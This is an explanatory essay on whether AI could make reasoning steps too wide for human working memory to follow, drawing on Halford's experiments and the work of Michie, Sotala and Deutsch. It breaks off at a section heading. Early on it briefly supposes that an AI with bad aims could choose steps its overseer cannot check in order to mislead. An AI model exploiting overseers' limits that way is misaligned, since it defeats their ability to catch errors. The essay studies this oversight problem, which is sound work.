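# Whether AI could reason in ways people cannot follow, given the limits of human working memory

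## The suggestion and the human limit it rests on

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information during thought. Psychologists have tried to measure its capacity since the 1950s, and many now put it at about four unfamiliar items. A computer need not have the same limit. Some people who think about AI safety have therefore suggested that an advanced AI might combine thirty or more factors in a single reasoning step, and that nobody could then check its conclusion by thinking it through.

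A doctor might ask an AI system whether a patient should start a new drug. She would normally weigh the patient's age, kidney function and one other medicine. The system answers no and cites thirty entries from the patient's record. Each entry matters only in combination with others. For example, the low sodium is harmless at this dose unless the patient is also losing weight, and the weight loss means little without the rash. The doctor can understand every entry, but she cannot keep all thirty in mind at once to see that together they justify the answer.

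The doctor in this invented case is the overseer, the person or system that must decide whether to accept an AI's conclusion or action. An overseer who cannot see why a step holds has trouble telling a sound step from a mistaken one, or from one that a system with bad aims chose in order to mislead. She may also not notice that she is having trouble. Graeme Halford, a psychologist whose experiment on this limit is described below, warned in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that an overloaded worker "may revert to a simplified version of the task", leave out some factors, and so make a wrong decision. He was thinking of jobs such as coordinating fire-fighting. An overseer of AI who did the same would approve a simpler argument than the one the AI had used.

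Here, a reasoning step is a move from premises to a conclusion that the reasoner makes at once, without recording anything in between. Following reasoning means seeing for oneself why each step holds and how the steps lead to the conclusion. Checking means establishing that a result is correct, whether or not one can follow how anyone reached it. For example, anyone with a pencil can check that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but the multiplication doesn't show how someone who started from 8,051 found the two factors.

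People respond to the suggestion in roughly three ways. Some think progress in AI will probably lead to reasoning that involves too many things at once for people to follow. Others think a person with enough paper, computer help and time can follow any reasoning. And some think the question matters less than it seems, because people can often check a result even when they can't follow the reasoning behind it.

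### Four ways in which reasoning can escape a person

An argument can be too long for a person to follow, where length is the number of steps it contains. A proof with a billion lines, each easy enough for a schoolchild, would take more than three hundred years to read at ten seconds a line.

A step can also be too wide. Its width is the number of factors a reasoner must consider together to make or judge the step. The doctor's problem is an example, with thirty factors in one step.

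Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it uses unfamiliar concepts. People who have not studied topology cannot understand "Every compact subset of a Hausdorff space is closed", but a student finds it fairly easy after some weeks on the subject. Finally, a reasoner may leave steps unwritten. If a chess master plays a strong move and says only that it looked right, an onlooker has no reasoning to follow, however simple the thinking behind the move was.

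These problems have different remedies. More time helps with length, study helps with unfamiliar concepts, and a fuller record or some means of inspecting the reasoner helps with missing steps. None of these is enough for a wide step, because the reader still has to consider thirty factors that matter only in combination. To follow such a step, the reader has to replace it with many narrow ones that give the same result (decomposition), or learn some of the factors so well that they merge in his mind.

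The suggestion is about width, or how many things a single step of reasoning must take into account at once, but much of the evidence offered for or against it is about something else. A computer-generated proof that nobody has time to read is evidence about length. When a language model answers correctly without writing out any working, each unwritten step might still be narrow. Grandmasters' bafflement at a chess program's move doesn't show whether the program searched a long way through simple positions, used a concept that human players have never named, or weighed dozens of features at once.

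### How much a person can hold

The most famous estimate of working memory's limit comes from the Harvard psychologist George Miller, who observed in 1956 that people can repeat back about seven items immediately after seeing or hearing them. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) recount in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* that Miller asked whether it was more than a coincidence that people can also sort stimuli into about six or seven categories. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed a large body of experiments and lowered the estimate to about four chunks, with a usual range of three to five. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned so well that it takes up one place in working memory.

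One of the tasks behind the lower number is simple enough to show where such figures come from. A participant glimpses an array of coloured squares. After a blank screen the array returns, and the participant decides whether one marked square has changed colour. Suppose the person holds *k* of the *N* squares in mind. The marked square is one of these with probability *k*/*N*, and then the answer is right. Otherwise the person guesses, and is right half the time. Write *H* for the share of changes that the person notices and *C* for the share of unchanged squares that the person correctly passes. Each equals *k*/*N* + ½(1 − *k*/*N*). Adding the two and subtracting one leaves *k*/*N*, so

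*k* = *N*(*H* + *C* − 1).

Somebody who sees eight squares and is right 75 per cent of the time in both cases has a *k* of 8 × 0.5, or four. Young adults usually average between three and four, although Morra and colleagues list experiments with averages of 4.9, 5.1 and 5.8.

Juan Pascual-Leone, who studies how children's thinking develops, defends a higher figure, putting adult capacity at up to seven. He argues that Cowan counts the things a person has in mind but leaves out the rules for acting on them, which also take up capacity. Cowan replies that Pascual-Leone's tasks give people time to rehearse and group items. Morra and colleagues gave the same people both kinds of task. In Pascual-Leone's task, a participant learns nine pairings of a visual feature with a key, then sees figures that combine two to eight of the features and presses every key that applies. Average capacity was one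 unit higher on this task than on one with briefly shown squares. Showing the squares for five seconds instead of about an eighth of a second also raised the score, which suggests that people used the extra time to recode or group what they saw. Morra and colleagues conclude that both tasks draw on the same capacity, and that comparing uses one unit of it in the squares task. If so, much of the disagreement is about what to count, and thirty interacting factors would far exceed any of these estimates.

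Psychologists also disagree about the form of the limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2024) describes two theories. On the "slots" theory, working memory has about four slots, each of which holds one item precisely, and any further items are lost, so the person guesses. On the "resource" theory, a person can hold any number of items, but they share a fixed resource, so each added item makes the others vaguer. The theories predict different failures for an overseer. The doctor would remember four entries exactly and none of the other twenty-six if the slots theory is right, but would remember all thirty vaguely if the resource theory is right. In either case, she could not confirm a conclusion that depends on exactly how the entries modify one another.

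Soni and Frank think the two theories can be reconciled through chunking that loses detail. A shopper who has to buy milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas can remember dairy, bread and fruit, but may then be unsure in the shop which fruit to buy. They simulated two brain regions that manage working memory and trained the simulation to remember colours. Versions that could merge similar colours did better than versions that could not, even when the versions without merging had more storage places than there were colours to store. The spare places made it harder for the network to learn where to put each colour and where to find it again. This small simulation of one laboratory task is weak evidence, but it gives a reason to doubt that more storage alone gives a learning system wider reasoning.

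*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) examines what runs out when a person reaches the limit. Twenty students in each of two experiments watched lists of two, four, six or eight words appear, one word a second, in a row of frames. A question mark then appeared in one of the frames, and the student tried to pick the word that had been there from a set of candidates, some from the list and some new. Students made more errors on longer lists, and in nearly all the additional errors they chose the wrong word from the list. When Oberauer drew the words from a pool of 1,198 nouns, students hardly ever chose a new word. They did so somewhat more often when he reused the same sixteen words, but still much less often than they chose a wrong word from the list.

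So even after eight words the students knew quite well which words they had seen. They had lost track of which word went where. Oberauer calls the link between an item and its place a binding, and concludes that working memory limits the number of new bindings a person can keep up, while memory for the items themselves barely suffers. (He allows that long-term memory may be what preserves the items.)

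Reasoning depends heavily on bindings. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* gives the example of understanding that a mountain is larger than a molehill. A person has to assign the mountain to the role of the larger thing and the molehill to the role of the smaller. Swapping them makes the thought false, even though its parts are the same. If Oberauer is right, the doctor might well remember most of the thirty entries and still be unable to keep track of which modifies which.

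### The cake problems

Halford and his collaborators measure the limit in reasoning directly. They define the relational complexity of a step as the number of things a person has to relate in a single decision. "Larger than" relates two things. Addition relates three (the two numbers and their sum), and a proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 relates four. Most two-year-olds can relate two things and most five-year-olds three, according to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, and young adults reach their limit at four.

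This definition needs a rule for when a person has to consider pieces of information together, since people will consider them one at a time if they can. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to critics, Halford and his co-authors say that a person must consider pieces of information jointly when they interact. For example, if Tom, John and Stan are ranked by how smart they are, "John is smarter than Stan" puts John first or second, and "Tom is smarter than John" puts him second or third. A person needs both sentences to work out that John is second. The same is true of statistical interactions, with more variables. If the effect of one factor depends on the value of another, nobody can interpret either factor alone.

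In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain (2005) therefore tested people on interactions between variables. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting this type of data. Each problem paired bar graphs of made-up results on an everyday topic with an incomplete verbal description, and participants chose the wording that fitted the graphs. Every variable had only two values.

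One of the topics was cake. The table below uses the four factors from Du and Sun's later version of the task, described in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (2022): fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, iced or plain, and rich or low-fat. The ratings are invented. Each number is the height of one bar, which shows how much people like that cake.

| | Chocolate, fresh | Chocolate, frozen | Carrot, fresh | Carrot, frozen |
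|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, iced | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Rich, plain | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Low-fat, iced | 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Low-fat, plain | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

In the top row, people prefer fresh cake to frozen by one point when it is chocolate and by three points when it is carrot. This two-point increase in the preference is a two-way interaction, which takes four bars to show.

The second row shows plain cakes, where the preference for fresh rises from two points for chocolate to three for carrot. This increase is one point greater for iced cakes. That difference is a three-way interaction, and showing it takes eight bars.

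The bottom two rows add the fourth factor. The preference for fresh rises by four points for low-fat iced cakes, from one to five, and by one point for low-fat plain cakes, from one to two. Icing therefore makes a three-point difference to the increase for low-fat cakes, compared with one point for rich cakes. The correct sentence would have to state that the preference for fresh over frozen grows from chocolate to carrot, that it grows more for iced cakes than for plain, and that this difference between iced and plain is larger for low-fat cakes than for rich ones. Halford, quoted by the University of Queensland, describes the four-way problems as requiring "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars". A fifth factor would double the number of bars from sixteen to thirty-two and add another layer of relations.

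A four-way problem also involves more reading than a three-way problem, and the extra reading alone might make people fail. To control for this, Halford and his colleagues compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which together had the same number of bars and about the same number of words. They also compared one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems. Each comparison kept the amount of material roughly constant and varied how much of it a person had to relate at once.

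Accuracy and speed both fell markedly from three-way to four-way problems, and on five-way problems the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell as well. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release on the experiment, reports that after the harder problems some participants said they "kept losing information" or "just lost track". Another said that everything fell apart and they had to go back. These remarks fit Oberauer's account fairly well, since the information was in the graphs and the participants lost track of how it fit together.

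Du and Sun gave the cake task to 86 college students in China, most of whom knew little about statistical interactions. The students saw a worked example and did a practice problem at each level, then answered two problems of each kind, each with four options. Text and graphs stayed on the screen until the student chose an answer.

| Problem | Students with both problems right (of 86) | Share of all answers right | Mean solution time |
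|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of two-way interactions | 75 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 65 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Pair of three-way interactions | 63 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 50 | 72% | 65 seconds |

With the reading load matched, accuracy fell gradually, by eight percentage points from two factors to three and by twelve from three to four. Fifty of the 86 students got both four-way problems right, compared with about five expected from guessing, so most college students can handle four interacting factors if they have a minute. Du and Sun did not test five. The evidence for a collapse at five comes from Halford's 30 participants. One experiment of that size is weak evidence for a sharp limit, even though the participants were well qualified and the result agrees with a lot of other work on working memory.

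Du and Sun mainly wanted to know whether a warm-up would help. About half the students first completed analogies between distant subjects (a furnace burns coal, as a stomach "burns" food), while the others only judged such analogies. Those who had completed them solved the four-way problems faster, in 60 seconds rather than 70, but were not reliably more accurate. General preparation like this apparently does little to raise the limit, unlike knowledge of the particular material.

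### Chunks and expertise

*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* describes a baker who thinks "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single operation, which takes up one place in working memory. The letters I, B and M also take up one place for people who know the company, but three for people who don't. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, review experiments in which people remember three or four chunks whether each chunk is a single word or a familiar string of words such as "leather brief case". On their account, working memory holds a pointer to each chunk, as a program might hold the address of some data, and the contents stay in long-term memory until the person unpacks them. Groups that people form on the spot also help, though generally less than groups they have known for years.

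People with room for four things in working memory think about anything complicated by chunking, or grouping several ideas into one. *Draft/WIP: The Working Memory Hypothesis*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that nobody can invent an idea with "30 moving parts" that must be considered at once until people find a way to see it as fewer parts. A newcomer to a concept made of five smaller ones needs five places for it, but after enough practice needs only one, which leaves room to combine it with something else. The post offers this as a hypothesis about human researchers, gives no data, and doesn't discuss how an AI might reason. But it does raise the question that matters for an AI's wide steps, which is whether people could learn to see the thirty factors as four.

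Combining several things into one chunk hides the relations among them. *Planning Following Stroke*, a study that applies Halford's theory to patients, uses speed as an example. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation among three quantities. A driver who reads the speedometer has recoded that relation as one thing, the position of a pointer on a dial, which is enough for keeping to the limit. But to work out what happens to the speed if the same trip takes twice as long, the driver must unpack the chunk and go back to the three quantities. Similarly, an overseer who judges an argument in large chunks won't see an error inside a chunk without unpacking it.

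Halford and his colleagues wanted to measure the limit itself, so they had to stop participants from getting round it. They invented the data, so nobody could arrive with a ready-made chunk for how icing affects people's taste for frozen carrot cake. They also used interactions between variables, which a person can't work out by settling some of the variables first and then setting them aside. They made one deliberate concession by using wording that encouraged participants to treat the lowest-level difference, such as the preference for fresh over frozen, as a single entity. The participants had training in reading such graphs, but it gave them no knowledge of these particular patterns, so even people who knew the format well failed at five factors.

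### What the number four measures

The number four describes how many things a person can relate unaided when the material is unfamiliar and the person has to take it in all at once. The limit no longer applies if any of these conditions changes. On paper, a person could solve a four-way cake problem with fifteen subtractions and a five-way problem with thirty-one. An expert's four chunks may contain hundreds of facts. The figure also doesn't limit how many factors a whole argument can involve, because, as Halford and his co-authors insist in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, the load depends on what a person processes in a given step, not on the total amount of information in the task.

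Width in this sense depends on how a problem is solved, so the same problem can be wide or narrow. Halford and his co-authors ask what day tomorrow is if Friday falls five days after the day before yesterday. Most people struggle with this. If the days are numbered from Sunday as 1 and tomorrow is *x*, the question becomes *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which gives 4, or Wednesday. Each line of the arithmetic relates at most three numbers. The hard part is finding the translation, because that seems to require grasping the whole structure first.

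The limit also excludes much of what human minds do. Halford and his co-authors apply it only to thinking that represents relations explicitly, and they exempt associative processes and specialised processes that handle a narrow range of inputs. Recognising a friend's face is a plausible example. It draws on many features at once without noticeable effort, and nobody can explain the grounds for it afterwards. So people already make some judgements from many factors at once that they cannot follow themselves. When an AI weighs thirty factors at once, it may be doing something closer to recognising a face than to solving a thirty-way version of the cake problem, and the two would call for different kinds of scrutiny.

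Halford's experiment shows that people cannot take in a five-way relation at a glance or in their heads. The cake problems were not designed to test whether people can understand one by other means. Halford went further than his result supports when he told the University of Queensland that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it". Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about five-dimensional space by doing algebra a line at a time, though probably very few of them can picture the space.

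## The case that AI could reason in steps too large for people

People worried about machine methods that nobody could follow long before language models existed. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, was writing about the danger by 1977. He took his examples mostly from chess and industrial control, and attributed the problem to a difference between what is easy for a computer and what is easy for a brain.

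### Michie's human window

A child who expects a lot of questions about square roots could learn a procedure for calculating each root when asked. Or she could square every number that might come up, write the results in order, and look up the roots in her list. The list takes much more memory than the procedure but much less calculation. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, put computer programs on a scale between these two extremes, which they call look-ahead and look-up. A look-ahead chess program works out the consequences of each possible move, while a look-up program finds the position in a table and plays the move stored beside it.

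Neither extreme helps a person who wants to know the reason for a move. The look-ahead program can print every position it considered, but there may be a hundred million of them, and the look-up program can only return the same move again. Michie and Johnston argued that people can understand a program only if it falls in a narrow band between the extremes, which they called the human window, where it needs no more memory or calculation than a human brain can supply. By their estimates, a brain makes about 18 elementary discriminations a second, holds seven items in short-term memory and takes two seconds to fetch a chunk from long-term memory. They thought such figures might be wrong by about half.

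van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, make the idea more exact by asking two questions about a method: whether a person can understand it, and whether a person can carry it out. The table applies both to a chess endgame.

| Method | Memory | Calculation | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search every line of play to the end | Very little | Enormous | Yes, it needs only the rules of chess | No, short-term memory fails after a few moves |
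| Divide the endgame into stages, each with its own goal, and search within a stage | Some | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Look up every position in a table | Enormous | Very little | No, the table gives no reasons | Yes, as with a telephone directory |

The human window is the overlap, where a person can do both.

Programmers have a good reason to leave the window, because programs outside it often work better. Michie and Johnston imagine an opponent, the "technomorph", who says that a machine should use whatever method suits its hardware rather than copy the brain's defects. They concede that he is right about efficiency, but they worry about putting an efficient program in charge of something important. The Dutch steel company Hoogovens installed a highly automated rolling mill in 1975, and output fell. The operators didn't understand the theory behind the control programs, so they stood back and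 intervened too late, and sometimes they left the control posts unmanned. Michie and Johnston conclude that the nearer danger is "not the ultra-intelligent machine but the ultra-clever machine". They want programmers to give up some performance for clarity, and think this affordable because machines are getting cheaper relative to people.

Part of the warning was overstated. The book predicted that the computers of the 1990s would be unusable if designers did not change their approach. But designers changed the screens far more than the programs behind them, and people kept using computers.

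Michie (1989) extended the argument from chess to science in a lecture to Canadian computer professionals that covered limits on the solutions people can grasp and protein prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold later learned to predict the shapes of many proteins without giving biologists a theory of folding they could apply. In the revised text, *Brute Force in Chess and Science* (1990), Michie allowed that someone might one day master the computer's way of playing queen against rook, but thought queen and pawn against queen already too complex. Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*, quoted the passage to support his conjecture that perfect chess has no general strategy a person could grasp. Marc Le Brun, a correspondent of his, replied that "the presence of complexity is not evidence for the absence of simplicity", and that a simpler method might win in a few more moves.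 Le Brun has a point, because a player only needs to win, and the shortest win may be much harder to explain than a slightly longer one.

People cannot follow Michie's two extremes because one is too long and the other lacks reasons. Neither shows that a single step could have too many parts for a person to follow. That argument also needs a premise about how many things a mind can combine at once.

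### The argument in four premises

Several writers have supplied parts of this argument, and it is strongest when the parts are put together:

1. People's reasoning steps are narrow. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reports that people's mental simulations tend to stop at "around three causal factors and six transition states".
2. Some useful ideas have many parts that a reasoner must consider together. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, writes in *Draft/WIP* that there are ideas "you just can't invent" if they require thirty moving parts at once.
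3. Machines need not share the human limit. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists the hardware advantages of digital minds and adds that "it looks like better memory should be feasible".
4. Training and competition favour methods that work, whether or not people can follow them. Michie and Johnston feared systems "tuned by economic pressures to perform its task with machine-efficient inscrutability".

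AI systems trained on hard enough problems will therefore probably learn to make useful reasoning steps that are too large for anyone to hold in working memory.

The claims about people and about training are empirical, and researchers can test them now. The claim about machines is an engineering claim that somebody could settle by building such a machine. The claim about useful ideas is partly mathematical, because an idea "needs" thirty parts together only if there is no way to reach the same result with fewer parts at a time. The conclusion is only that people couldn't take in such a step as it stands. They might still be able to break it up or learn to see it as fewer parts.

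### How much a person combines

In Halford's experiment, well-qualified people did no better than chance with five interacting factors. This is good evidence that people reason in narrow steps when the material is new and they have no aids. Sotala adds evidence from people at work. His figure of three causal factors comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how experts imagine events in advance, as when a firefighter pictures how a rescue harness will pull on an injured person. Klein suspected that working memory sets the limit but didn't establish this.

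Good forecasters seem to use more than three factors. Sotala describes a forecaster in one of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's contests who had to judge whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in November 2014. The Saudis had large enough reserves to tolerate low prices. But they needed higher prices to pay for social spending, and they might also have thought cuts futile while American drilling was booming and world demand was falling. The forecaster wrote "Feels no-ish, 80%", and the Saudis did not support cuts. Sotala points out that the word "feels" suggests the forecaster had no model with explicit rules for how these factors interacted. The forecaster may have weighed them more in the way people recognise a face than in the way they solve a cake problem.

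A man whose stroke had damaged his working memory wrote in an online discussion that he could still handle simple problems but lost track as soon as a problem had a second level of indirection. He called the effect "highly nonlinear" and thought it counted against the physicist David Deutsch's view that people can understand anything. About two weeks into his recovery, however, he reinvented the idea of a list and felt that he had suddenly become much smarter, which is rather good evidence that simple aids can help a lot. We can't tell from one person's account how much was due to the loss of working memory and how much to other effects of the stroke, but the account makes it plausible that a modest difference in capacity could matter a lot for what a mind can do unaided.

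### Ideas with thirty parts

Arnold's working memory hypothesis is that the limit on human working memory holds back progress in whole fields of research. He predicts that people can build only theories that never require them to hold more than four to ten chunks in mind at once. He admits that he made up the ten to allow for what whiteboards add. He calls repackaging larger ideas "distillation", and thinks it explains some of the success of Bell Labs, where a specialist who wanted to understand an idea could walk down the hall and question its inventor.

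If Arnold is right, an AI that could hold thirty parts in working memory could reach some ideas long before people had distilled them. But people can repackage ideas, so the hypothesis predicts only that people would lag behind such an AI, not that they could never catch up.

The hypothesis is also hard to test. Once people understand a theory, a defender of the hypothesis can always say they must have packed it into few enough chunks, so no theory people have could count against the hypothesis. Supporting evidence would have to come from ideas nobody has had. Halford avoided this circularity by using invented data, but nobody can do the same for the history of physics.

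The limited evidence suggests that good reasoning often needs surprisingly few factors. Sotala retells Klein's example of a professor who simulated in his head how Poland would change from socialism to a market economy. He used only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange as variables, and was fairly accurate. Less sophisticated experts named only two variables and ran no simulation. The professor's main mistake was to expect unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive factories. One more variable might have corrected most of this error. Tetlock's best forecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, and Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors.

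Sotala infers that an AI could gain a lot from small increases in the number of variables it considers. The same evidence is a reason to doubt that many useful steps need thirty variables. This is only partly reassuring for an overseer, because people begin to fail at about five variables and could not follow a step with seven that all interact without aids.

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram offers a better candidate for a task with many parts in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025). He observes that people learned to fly helicopters by hand but couldn't fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying, because there were too many degrees of freedom to manage at once. Yet engineers designed those controllers and understand them. Unlike a pilot in flight, they could work at a desk and deal with one part at a time. Of the four premises, the claim that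 some useful ideas need many parts at once has the least evidence.

### Minds better in kind

Some advantages that writers expect machines to have would not make their reasoning steps larger. According to the reading group summary *Superintelligence 5*, digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons, and they wouldn't have to fit inside a skull. A mind that was only faster would take more steps per second, but each would be the same size. Bostrom thinks better architectures and learning algorithms, which he calls "qualitative" advantages, may matter even more than processing power and memory, although they are harder to predict. Larger reasoning steps would be one of these advantages. But *Superintelligence 5* also reports that each form of superintelligence could lead to the others, and so could indirectly do the same tasks. A machine that was only faster might get the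 same results by designing one that reasons in larger steps.

Sotala suggests an architecture based on LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which pieces of information compete for attention and the winner is broadcast to the whole system. His version would allow several winners. With the Saudi question, one stream of attention might investigate the kingdom's finances while another investigated oil prices. Both would add what they learned to a shared memory, and a supervising stream would decide where to spend effort. Human forecasters who worked in teams and shared information did better than individuals with comparable training, which Sotala takes as a sign that parallel work helps. This system would be powerful, but its steps would not necessarily be wide. Each stream could reason narrowly and an overseer could read the streams one after another, so only the final weighing of their results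 would have to be wide.

Sotala also mentions computer models with thousands or tens of thousands of variables, but a model that large may use only a few of them in each step. A weather model, for example, typically updates each point of the atmosphere from a few points around it, so it takes an enormous number of small steps.

A large computer memory is not the same as a large working memory. Sotala notes that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a human brain would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory. Differences in working memory between people may depend on how well they separate relevant information from irrelevant, which is more like software than hardware.

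The computation needed to consider factors together can also grow much faster than the number of factors. Four factors form 6 pairs and thirty form 435, which a computer can check easily. But if any subset of the factors might matter, four factors have 16 subsets and thirty have more than a billion. If order matters as well, four factors have 24 arrangements and thirty have about 3 × 10³², far more than any computer could examine. So a machine that took useful steps with thirty factors would have to ignore nearly all the possible combinations, and it would need to have learned which ones to ignore. This gives no reason to think machines must stop at four factors, but the number they can handle at once depends on how the factors interact, and nobody can work it out from the hardware alone.

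Wolfram expects larger minds to be better mainly because they would have more shortcuts. In many systems, he argues, the only general way to find out what will happen is to apply the rules step by step. But every such system also contains regularities that let an observer jump ahead, as an astronomer can predict an eclipse without tracing the Moon's path minute by minute. Brains store these shortcuts as concepts. A bigger brain could keep more of them in mind, and its larger working memory could handle more deeply nested sentences. A person listening to it might understand only fragments, as a dog hearing a discussion of philosophy recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

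Other parts of the essay support the opposite view. Wolfram holds that all computing systems above a rather low threshold are capable of equally sophisticated computation, so a larger mind would not belong to a higher class. He finds that most higher abstractions don't feel "structurally different" once he understands them. Programming ideas that seemed abstruse when he began designing his computer language forty years ago now take only education to understand. He suspects that still higher abstractions would take a mixture of more education and a better brain.

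These are one designer's impressions, not experimental results, but they help to separate the question of what a mind can eventually work out from the question of how much it can do in one step. A universal ceiling on computation applies only to the first, since a person with a pencil and unlimited time could carry out a supercomputer's calculation without ever grasping more than a line of it at once.

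### What training rewards

A learning algorithm changes a system in whatever way improves its score, so it doesn't favour reasoning that people can follow unless the score rewards clarity. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, gave an early example. Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist, spent months writing a program to tell whether a player in a chess endgame was about to lose a knight. He also gave a learning algorithm 715 positions, each described by 49 features, and in 34 seconds it produced a decision tree with 84 tests. The tree was as accurate as his own program and ran five times faster, but a chess master found it "completely opaque".

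Anyone could apply Quinlan's tree by answering its questions one at a time, without holding much in mind at once. Understanding why it works is harder, because the meaning of each answer depends on the answers before it. Halford's participants failed to follow this kind of interaction, so the tree is better evidence than Michie's table of moves about how much a person would have to hold in mind at once. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the master may have been baffled by the unfamiliar features or the number of tests.

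Training sometimes produces rules that people can understand. Michie also describes a program that learned to diagnose soybean diseases from 307 cases. On 376 new cases its rules were more than 99 per cent accurate, against 83 per cent for rules that researchers had drawn up with Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in those diseases. After much work, Jacobsen raised the accuracy of his own rules to 93 per cent. He then gave up and adopted the machine's rules for his own reference, which he could hardly have done without understanding them. Chess players also understood some of the machine-made rules for endgames.

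Michie's remedy for opaque rules was to make the learning system divide its problem into parts. A thunderstorm forecaster built this way had thirty modules, each with one decision rule, and could explain its reasoning on request. In a number of test cases it compared favourably with the American national forecasting centre. So people who ask for clarity sometimes get it with little loss of accuracy. The premise about training still holds when nobody asks for clarity, or when the clear method performs worse and the developer has competitors.

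Sotala generally expects machines to outdo people, but gives a reason their reasoning might still look familiar. Human experts learn to pick out the fewest cues they need to decide what to do, and machine learning is also meant to discard irrelevant information. If both lead toward the most compact description of the same world, people and machines may end up with roughly the same concepts.

### Whether a small memory makes a better thinker

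One objection to the argument is that a limited memory is useful. People who can't keep thirty things in mind have to look for an idea that reduces them to three, and such an idea usually applies to new cases too. A mind with a much larger memory might never look for it. Wolfram makes a similar point when he says that brains have to use abstraction because, unlike computers, they can't go through all the steps. Soni and Frank's simulation gives the objection slight experimental support, because it remembered colours better when it could merge similar ones. If the objection is right, the best AI systems will reason with a few good concepts at a time, and people may be able to learn those concepts.

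But machines also benefit from abstraction. Van Emden and Vellino compare programs for the same endgame by how much memory and calculation each requires. Near either extreme, a program can save a lot of one by using a little more of the other, so the cheapest computer that could play the endgame would run a program between these extremes, which groups positions by meaningful features. Van Emden and Vellino call it a "curious situation" that introducing concepts saves money. The full game has about 10⁵⁰ legal positions, too many for any memory to hold in a complete table, so a strong program has to find regularities whether or not anybody wants to understand it.

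There is less pressure to find abstractions as hardware gets cheaper. Van Emden and Vellino acknowledge that even the cheapest computers on sale can now store the complete table for the chess endgame of queen against rook. A system with far more memory than a brain would still need abstractions for hard problems, but it could stop looking for them sooner than a person could.

An AI could also combine more of its abstractions at once. A physicist can hold only about four concepts in working memory, however good they are, and a machine with the same concepts and room for twenty could relate them in ways she could not take in at once. The machine's concepts might also be unfamiliar to her. Wolfram estimates that human languages have about 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can easily contain millions of internal patterns that resemble concepts, most of them unnamed. He isn't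 sure how many of these are useful outside the particular network. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will reason with thirty unrelated facts at a time, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will combine seven or eight unfamiliar concepts in a step too large for a person who hasn't yet learned them to follow.

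## The case that people can follow anything with paper, computers and time

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can come to understand anything that can be understood. He was replying partly to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If Deutsch is right, steps in a machine's reasoning that are too wide for human working memory are a temporary obstacle that people could overcome by writing things down, building tools and learning new concepts.

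### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch argues that if a human brain is too slow or has too little memory to follow some reasoning, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper. He holds that no other mind could perform a kind of calculation that people can't, because brains and computers are both universal, which means that either can carry out any computation the other can, given enough time and memory.

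Deutsch thinks anyone who believes the brain lacks something that more speed and memory couldn't provide has to name the missing thing and explain why people can't acquire it. Otherwise they are only claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that has an explanation, and that a true AI would be one too. In a passage that the mathematician Haggstrom (2022) quotes, he infers that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind" and that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". Haggstrom finds this unconvincing, especially the last phrase. A mind that did in an hour what takes people a century might be able to explain only what people can, but most people would call the difference in speed important.

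The worry about working memory falls under Deutsch's first possibility, because the limit is on a kind of memory. So it matters whether tools can make up for limited working memory, not just limited storage.

Deutsch went further in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that all our hardware limitations "boil down to speed and memory capacity" and that people can raise both to the level of any other entity. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argued, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He added that even if mathematical insight depended on a special part of the brain, that part would exchange ordinary electrical and chemical signals with the rest, so an artificial device that produced the same signals could replace it.

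A notebook gives the doctor more storage without enlarging her working memory. A device in her brain might enlarge it, but nobody can yet build one. This version of the argument suggests that some future person could follow a step with thirty factors, which doesn't help an overseer who has to judge one now.

Patel doubted that anyone could expand the brain's memory and speed so easily, but he put the point off and never pressed it directly. He came close when he asked whether a computer smaller than the universe could simulate all of it. Deutsch said it would run out of memory and time, but he insisted that those limits are separate from limits on what a computer can compute in principle. Patel also asked whether a finite supply of matter would put a ceiling on knowledge. Deutsch said that cosmology changes too fast to tell, and that such a ceiling would come from the universe and not from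 our hardware. These are reasonable answers about what minds can do in principle, but they don't address how much a person can take in during an afternoon.

### The comparison with a universal computer

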